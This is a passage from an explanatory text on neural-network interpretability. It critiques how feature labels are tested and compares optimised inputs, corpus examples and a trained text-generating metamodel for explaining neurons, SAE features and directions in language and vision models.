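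DAFI's final scores are probably too high, because the agent chooses its label using the same scores that the paper reports. It may also rewrite the test texts when a label fails. Suppose a label passes if at least four of five new texts activate the feature, and the true activation rate is only 60%. The label has a 34% chance of passing a single attempt, but a 98% chance of passing at least one of ten independent attempts. DAFI scores 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for an earlier agent, SAGE, and part of that difference could come from such selection. Testing the final label on fresh texts that the agent never sees would remove this advantage.

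### When the test input causes the result

A constructed input may be unlike anything in the model's training data. Texts consisting of the single token "InThe" are rare, and activations near the start of a text are often unusual anyway. The drawn curves have the same weakness. Cammarata and colleagues found that changes too small for most people to notice could shift a neuron's activation by several standard deviations. A surprising activation on one drawing is therefore weak evidence, much weaker than a smooth response over hundreds of drawings. For text, researchers can check the probability the model assigns to each constructed sentence and leave out any that are far less probable than ordinary sentences. They should also test whether an effect found in short texts survives in longer, natural ones.

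Edits can also change more than the researcher intends. In the "Hey Jude" example, removing the quotation marks may also change the next token, because many tokenisers treat "Hey" after a quotation mark and "Hey" after a space as different tokens. Part of the effect of 7.3 could therefore come from the changed token rather than the missing quotation marks. Putting the title in brackets would help to separate these two effects, since "Hey" would still directly follow a punctuation mark. Similarly, an image editor that turns a dog into a cat may change the lighting or the sofa behind it. It helps to include some edits that should have no effect. If replacing an irrelevant object lowers the activation by 2 on average, a fall of 2 after replacing the dog is very little evidence that the dog mattered.

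The most serious limit is that a test covers only the alternatives that someone thought of. For example, one of DAFI's labels for the feature that responds to "InThe" mentioned only Italian words such as "nel" and "nella". The label got a perfect score on a demanding test, because all the texts that fitted it activated the feature and none of the boundary texts did. Yet it omitted the token with the highest activation in the probe, as well as the English "the" in most of Neuronpedia's examples. The boundary texts apparently contained nothing that would have exposed the omission.

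A vocabulary probe needs no hypothesis, but it covers only one token at a time. Trying every pair of tokens in a single context would take 255,994², or about 66 billion, texts, and an exhaustive search for features that depend on a whole sentence is infeasible. Random samples from several corpora, including weak activations, are therefore still the best source of hypotheses nobody has thought of, which constructed inputs can then test.

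### What the unit does once it activates

Even a label that passes every test on inputs may be wrong about the unit's role in the network. Huang and colleagues tested this role separately, using tasks that GPT-2 XL always solved, such as putting a verb in the past tense or naming a country's capital. For each task, they selected a share of the neurons in three ways: by the GPT-4 scores of the relevant labels, by how well the neurons' activations on the test inputs matched the concept, and at random. They then replaced the selected neurons' activations with those from a different prompt, as in the earlier example with years.

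Neurons that Huang and colleagues selected by label usually had no more effect than random ones. The only exception was the concept of numbers, and even there, selecting neurons by label worked far less well than selecting them by their activations on the test inputs. Constructed inputs were therefore a much better guide to which neurons matter than published labels. But the effect came from large groups of neurons. In the first layer, the 20% that best matched the concept accounted for 80% of the effect, and Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough.

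*From Input to Output* estimates how often an SAE feature's inputs and effects differ in meaning. It examined 215 features for which DAFI had found well-supported descriptions of both, and classified 70.7% of the pairs as having different meanings. In most of these pairs, the two meanings are still related. One feature responds to tourism and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. Another responds to the word "progress" and, for no apparent reason, promotes British forms such as "whilst". The percentage depends on how close two meanings must be to count as the same, and two human raters agreed on the category for only 70% of a sample of 40 features.

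The link between a feature and its effect can also weaken when the wording changes. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". He built pairs of prompts that differed only in the names, and found SAE features that responded strongly to particular names. The model's preference for the right name, measured as the difference between its raw scores for the two names, averaged 3.7. Removing one of these name features reduced it by 0.7. With fifteen removed at once, the model still chose the right name in 98% of the prompts.

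Munigety then changed the content words, names and phrasing. The features affected the answer much less, even where they still activated as before. A test that only checked which inputs activate the features would have missed this, because the label still predicted the activations. The study covers one task and one small model, so it does not show how common such features are in larger models.

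## Optimised inputs compared with examples found in a corpus

In *activation maximisation*, an algorithm generates the test input, so the researcher doesn't have to choose one. The algorithm starts from an arbitrary input and changes it step by step to raise one unit's activation, and the result needn't resemble anything in a corpus. Dumitru Erhan and others introduced the method for image networks in 2009, and Le and colleagues soon used it alongside top examples to check their face neuron. Images made this way are often called feature visualisations.

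### How the penalty shapes the result

Most versions of the method look for the input

x* = argmax over x of [a(x) − λ R(x)]

where a(x) is the unit's activation, R(x) measures how unnatural the input is, and λ sets how much unnaturalness counts. For an image, the algorithm usually starts from random noise. It calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the quantity in brackets, moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats this many times.

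Penalising unnatural images during optimisation helps prevent the unrecognisable noise that optimisation often produces, but it also makes the picture depend partly on the researcher's idea of a natural image.

| Image | Activation a(x) | Penalty R(x) | Total, λ = 0 | Total, λ = 4 | Total, λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured noise | 40 | 10 | 40 | 0 | −40 |
| Many eyes without a face | 24 | 3 | 24 | 12 | 0 |
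| An ordinary dog's face | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The algorithm picks the noise if λ is 0, the eyes if λ is 4 and the dog's face if λ is 8. A reader who saw only the chosen image would conclude that the unit responds to nothing recognisable, to eyes or to dogs, depending on λ, although the unit is the same each time.

One simple penalty adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which discourages noise. In 2016 Anh Nguyen and others instead used a second network, trained to generate realistic images, to produce the candidates. The algorithm adjusts the second network's input rather than the pixels, so it can find only images that network can make.

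Researchers also choose how long to run the optimisation and how strongly to encourage variety when they make several images for one unit. They had tuned most of these settings on one network, GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), so Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had to devise a new procedure to compare several networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). Their procedure stops the optimisation at a comparable level of activation in each network and automatically adjusts how strongly it encourages variety. They made no optimised images for vision transformers because they knew of no generally accepted way to do so.

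### Do optimised images isolate causes?

Chris Olah and others popularised optimised inputs in 2017 and argued that they have an advantage over top examples. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces in photographs, so a list of photographs can't show which of the two a unit responds to. If only the eyes raise the activation, adding a face to an optimised image doesn't raise it further. The optimised image should therefore show what causes the activation, without the things that merely appear with it.

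The penalty weakens this argument. An image of eyes without a face is unnatural, so a penalty that is higher for such images will favour adding the face. The more an optimised image looks like a photograph, the more likely it is to include features that merely occur together in photographs.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, measured how well each kind of image helps people predict what activates a channel. In the main experiment, ten participants saw reference images for a channel of InceptionV1 and then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. They were right 82% of the time with optimised reference images and 92% with photographs, but did little better than chance with no reference images. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with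 photographs. In a second experiment with a single reference image, they were right 65% of the time with an optimised image and 73% with a photograph. Photographs also helped more than optimised images for channels that Olah and others had picked as particularly interpretable.

This test provides little evidence about what causes a unit to activate, because someone with the wrong concept could still pass it. If all the photographs that strongly activate the eye unit show dogs' faces, a participant who thinks the unit responds to faces will choose correctly every time. The reference and test photographs also came from the same collection, so participants could match their general appearance, which they couldn't do with optimised images.

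In 2021, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues designed a more direct test of Olah's claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activates a channel and made two copies, each with a plain square covering part of the picture. In one copy the square lowered the activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activates the channel more, a task that requires knowing which part of the picture matters.

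Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk were right 68% of the time with optimised reference images, 66% to 67% with other kinds, including top photographs, and 60% with none. Some may have reached 60% by assuming that the main object in a picture matters most. Zimmermann and colleagues found no substantial advantage for optimised images over simple alternatives, though the figures are uncertain by three or four percentage points, so a small advantage is still possible. The squares covering part of each picture were 90 pixels wide, or about 16% of the area if the pictures were 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for this network. A square that large will often cover both the eyes and much of the face, so the test can't measure whether people make the finest distinctions that an optimised image might reveal.

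The 2023 study extended the simpler test to nine vision models, with more than 130,000 responses. Optimised images were less helpful than photographs in every model tested with both. But people did much worse when the photographs they had to judge produced less extreme activations.

### When an optimised image can be trusted

An optimised image shows where a function is highest, but usually gives little information about the function's values elsewhere. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) call a visualisation method unreliable if two units can have the same visualisation but behave differently on relevant inputs.

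A linear unit is a simple case in which the optimum does reveal everything. Suppose that a(x) = ⟨w, x⟩ and that only inputs of length 1 are allowed. The best input then points in the same direction as w, and for every other input

a(x) = a(x*) ⟨x*, x⟩

Among inputs of length 1, a linear unit with weights w = (3, 4) has its highest activation, 5, at x* = (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying 5 by the dot product of x* and the input (1, 0) gives 3, the correct activation for that input. A second unit could match the first wherever the first unit's activation is above 4 and be zero everywhere else. It would have the same optimum, but its activation on (1, 0) would be 0. The optimum and its activation are enough to predict the first unit's activation on other inputs only because we already know that the unit is linear.

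Geirhos and colleagues prove more generally that feature visualisation can be guaranteed to be reliable only if one already knows a lot about the network. The set of functions for which it is reliable is extremely small and does not include neural networks in general. A method without a guarantee can still be informative, as the 82% in the first human experiment suggests. Top examples don't determine the rest of a function either, but they are real inputs, so they show how the network responds to some photographs or sentences that it might actually receive.

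The second part of the paper describes a check that anyone with access to a network can run. If an optimised image for a "cat" unit shows what the unit responds to in cats, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. Even two photographs of cats don't activate exactly the same units, so their similarity is the most to expect. The similarity between photographs of a cat and an aeroplane gives a lower baseline. Geirhos and colleagues report that the network processes optimised images along largely different paths from natural ones. They conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images.

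The conclusion is a little too strong. A picture full of cats' eyes with no cat, background or shadow would activate different units along the way even if the "cat" unit does depend on eyes. Hand-drawn curves are also unlike photographs, but they helped to show what curve detectors respond to. Activating different units is good evidence that an optimised image isn't a typical input, and a reason to test its apparent meaning on natural images before believing it. Someone with access to a network can also alter it so that both optimised inputs and top dataset examples are misleading.

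### Why text is harder to optimise

An algorithm can improve an image by a series of tiny steps, because making a pixel one per cent brighter still leaves an image. It can't improve a text this way, because there is no token one per cent of the way from "dog" to "cat". Trying every text isn't feasible either, except when each text is a single token, as in a vocabulary probe.

One way around this is to let each position hold a mixture of tokens during optimisation and push the mixture towards a single token. Nina Poerner and others did this in 2018 for a small model that combined images and language. In 2020, Alex Bäuerle and James Wexler of PAIR, a research group at Google, used a similar approach in a blog post titled *What does BERT dream of?* The result consists of real tokens, but the method excludes any input between them that would produce a stronger activation.

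*Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* optimised a single position between BERT's opening and closing symbols for each of 924 randomly chosen neurons. The position could hold any weighted combination of the vocabulary, with no penalty for unnatural inputs. The optimised inputs raised the neurons' activations to 42.5 on average, about 33 times the 1.3 reached with the most activating single word.

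The optimised inputs did not resemble any word. Their cosine similarity with the nearest word in the vocabulary averaged 0.12, compared with 0.67 between "sofa" and "couch" and 0.15 between "sofa" and "unit". That average is about what a random vector would give. If the vocabulary's vectors pointed evenly in all directions, the nearest of BERT's 30,522 tokens to a random vector of 768 numbers would have a similarity of about 0.15. Real word vectors are less evenly spread, so this is only a rough guide. For one neuron in the first layer, the nearest words were "triple", "slightest" and "serie", but the comparison gives no reason to read anything into them.

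Single words reach only about 3% of a neuron's potential activation, but this doesn't establish the paper's claim that words can't faithfully account for what the neuron encodes. BERT never receives the optimised mixtures in ordinary use, so a neuron's response to them may have nothing to do with its role. The comparison also leaves out words in sentences, where they may activate a neuron much more strongly. The paper acknowledges that the optimised inputs may be the textual equivalent of meaningless noise images, and suggests adding a penalty in future work.

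The method did better on groups of neurons. For each of 100 words, the researchers took the 250 neurons that the word activated most strongly relative to each neuron's maximum over the vocabulary, and optimised an input for all 250 together. In 67% of cases, the word nearest to the result was the original word. For the group chosen with "crowd", the nearest words were "crowd", "crowds" and "audience". With only ten neurons, the method never recovered the word. The test is partly circular, because the word determined which neurons were in the group, but it shows that the optimisation can find a word when it uses enough of the neurons that the word strongly activates.

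Other methods use only real tokens and repeatedly swap one for another. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, tried two of them, GCG and EPO, on the language model Qwen3.6-27B. They took activation vectors from a middle-to-late layer, at random positions in web text, and searched for new texts whose activations point in the same direction. GCG maximises only the similarity in direction, while EPO also subtracts a penalty for text to which the model assigns low probability, as in the formula at the start of this section.

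On the same 64 targets, GCG and EPO both did worse than a search through a corpus of ten million tokens. Their strings had an average cosine similarity of 0.39 for GCG and 0.40 for EPO, and the best corpus passage scored about 0.17 higher than either. GCG's strings were about as improbable as random tokens, and EPO's read like fragments of several languages. GCG took about four and a half minutes per target on a fast processor, and EPO took more than 15. Both searches were short by the standards of optimisation, and their goals differed slightly from the score used for the comparison, so a better search might do better. With images, by contrast, the optimised input normally activates a unit more than anything in the dataset.

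### Training a language model to write the examples

De Schamphelaere and colleagues avoid a separate search for each direction by training a language model to write activating texts. They call it a MAEM, for "maximally-activating example metamodel". A metamodel is a language model trained to interpret the inside of another one, and here it starts as a copy of Qwen3.6-27B, the model under study. To ask it about a direction v, they add v to its own activations at a placeholder token, scaled to the length of the activation vector already there. The MAEM then writes a text x, and the original, unchanged model reads it. The score is

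s(v, x) = max over t of cos(v, h_t(x))

where h_t(x) is the original model's activation vector at token t. Using the cosine means that a token can't score highly just because its activation vector is unusually long.

Training has two stages. In the first, the MAEM learns from eight million pairs of a direction and a text. Half the directions are activation vectors, paired with the text that produced them, and half come from an SAE, paired with their top examples from a corpus. In the second stage, the MAEM writes eight texts for each direction, the original model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring texts more likely. This stage runs for 300 rounds, with 2,048 directions in each.

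The second stage applies a small penalty for length but none for unnatural text. The MAEM's texts are still fluent, probably because it began as a language model and was trained on real text in the first stage. Another language model assigned its texts slightly higher probability than the passages from which the activations came. De Schamphelaere and colleagues warn that longer training might still make it produce nonsense that scores well, since they have not tested how far the objective can be optimised.

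For 486 activation vectors from held-out text, a single MAEM text reached an average similarity of 0.76, and the best of eight reached 0.82. The best passage in the ten-million-token corpus averaged 0.57. One vector came from the word "contained" in a sentence about how milk varies between mothers. The MAEM generated a text about mothers whose guts contained different bacteria, with a similarity of 0.88, while no passage in the corpus exceeded 0.47.

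The corpus was small, however. Each doubling of its size raised the best similarity by about 0.025 over the sizes tested. If that rate continued, about 1.7 billion tokens would be enough to match a single MAEM text. The researchers didn't make this extrapolation, and the rate may well fall, but Neuroscope has already searched nine billion tokens for some models.

The results also depended on whether the corpus matched the target. The researchers had trained the MAEM only on English web text and the directions of an SAE built from that text. They then repeated the test in 21 other domains, including eight programming languages. The MAEM beat a search of English text in all 21, but it beat a search of the domain's own corpus in only 12 and lost in seven, including Hindi, Thai and two languages for writing formal proofs. For Japanese, the best passage from a Japanese corpus had an average similarity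 of 0.69, compared with 0.42 for the best English one.

### Stronger activations, narrower labels

The same model also wrote texts for 512 features of an SAE not used in its training. The best of eight texts activated the feature 89% of the time, and the best of 64 did so 94% of the time. On about 30% of the features, the best of eight exceeded the highest activation in the ten-million-token corpus. The results also depend on the SAE. On a sample of features from a much larger SAE, with about two million features, the best of eight texts activated the feature only about 46% of the time. The researchers suspect that this SAE's features are narrower and so harder to activate.

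High activations did not lead to better labels. A language model wrote one label for each feature from the 16 strongest of 64 MAEM texts, and another from the 16 strongest corpus passages. It then used each label to predict which of 40 new passages activated the feature, as 20 of them did. The labels from MAEM texts were accurate but too narrow. With them, the model accepted 38% of the activating passages and correctly rejected 99% of the others, compared with 71% and 91% with the labels from corpus passages.

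One feature responds to reports of scientific findings. The MAEM's strongest text reached an activation of 17.0, above the corpus peak of 15.7. But its top four texts were close variations on one sentence, in which an analysis identifies dozens of known compounds, so the resulting label described that sentence pattern. The corpus passages were about disease genes, a cancer drug and new genetic variants, and they led to a broader label about discovery and research findings. The broader label classified 88% of the test passages correctly, compared with 62% for the label from MAEM texts. The researchers chose this feature from those where the corpus label was clearly better. They also show a feature for the word "perpetuate" where the MAEM's label did better.

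De Schamphelaere and colleagues attribute the gap to a lack of diversity, which they measured with the Vendi score. The score can be read as the number of effectively different texts in a set, so for eight texts it ranges from 1 if they are identical to 8 if they are completely unrelated. The MAEM's texts scored 2.2 and the corpus passages 2.9. The training objective makes repetition likely because it rewards each text separately. If one sentence pattern activates a feature most, writing it eight times gets a higher reward than writing one example of each thing the feature responds to. Researchers who optimise images often add a term that rewards variety for this reason, but the MAEM's objective has no such term.

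The explanation is plausible but unproven. When the researchers chose the 16 most varied of the 64 texts instead of the 16 strongest, the share of activating passages accepted rose only to about 40%. This doesn't rule out their explanation, because a meaning missing from all 64 texts would be missing from any 16 of them. A fairer test would be to train a second MAEM with a reward for variety. The comparison also favoured the corpus, because the test passages were web text, like the corpus passages but unlike some of the MAEM's texts, and because the label writer saw nearly twice as much text from the corpus.

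Both lists contained only the most strongly activating texts available, so a bias towards strong activations can't explain the gap. The labels from MAEM texts missed more passages than the other labels at every level of activation. Even at its highest activations, a feature may respond to several kinds of text, and a search of separate documents is more likely to find them than a generator that has learned to produce one kind that works.

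### Where each source finds what the other misses

The features that the MAEM failed to activate were mostly rare. In the rarest quarter of the sample, the best of eight texts activated the feature 62% of the time, compared with 97% or 98% in the other three quarters. The MAEM also failed more often on features that depend on the structure of a document. In a larger sample, it failed on 38% of the features tied to a template and 25% of those for lists or tables, but on fewer than 2% of those for a topic.

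Many of these features are active thousands of times in a large corpus, so text that activates them exists. Another language model, which was given 16 corpus passages for each feature but not its direction, wrote texts that activated 95% of the features, compared with 89% for the MAEM on the same set. The passages evidently contain context that the MAEM doesn't get from the direction alone. Further training on such passages raised the share of features that the MAEM missed from 12% to 25%.

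The corpus was much less useful for the steering vectors that the researchers built for 334 known concepts. Adding one of these vectors to a model's activations pushes the model's output towards a concept. A language model read eight texts for each vector and tried to pick the right concept from ten. It succeeded 96% of the time with MAEM texts and 61% with the best corpus passages.

The difference was even larger for 32 small add-ons, each trained to make the model produce three particular words after a trigger. When the MAEM was given the direction that an add-on writes into the model, 85% of its texts contained at least one of the three words. For the top corpus passages, which were tested for half of the add-ons, the figure was 2%. The 85% is an upper limit, because each direction can be read with either sign and the researchers kept the one that worked better. But texts for one add-on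 almost never contained another's words, so luck doesn't explain the result.

The MAEM's texts hardly activated these directions. Their best similarity averaged 0.07, no higher than a corpus search achieves for a random direction, while the uninformative corpus passages reached 0.09. Ranking the texts by activation would therefore have put the uninformative passages first. This may be because the added direction influences the MAEM's own writing, much as a steering vector would, so that it names the concept without finding text that activates the direction. If so, these texts are closer to labels than to examples, and running the original model on them can't confirm what they seem to show about the direction.
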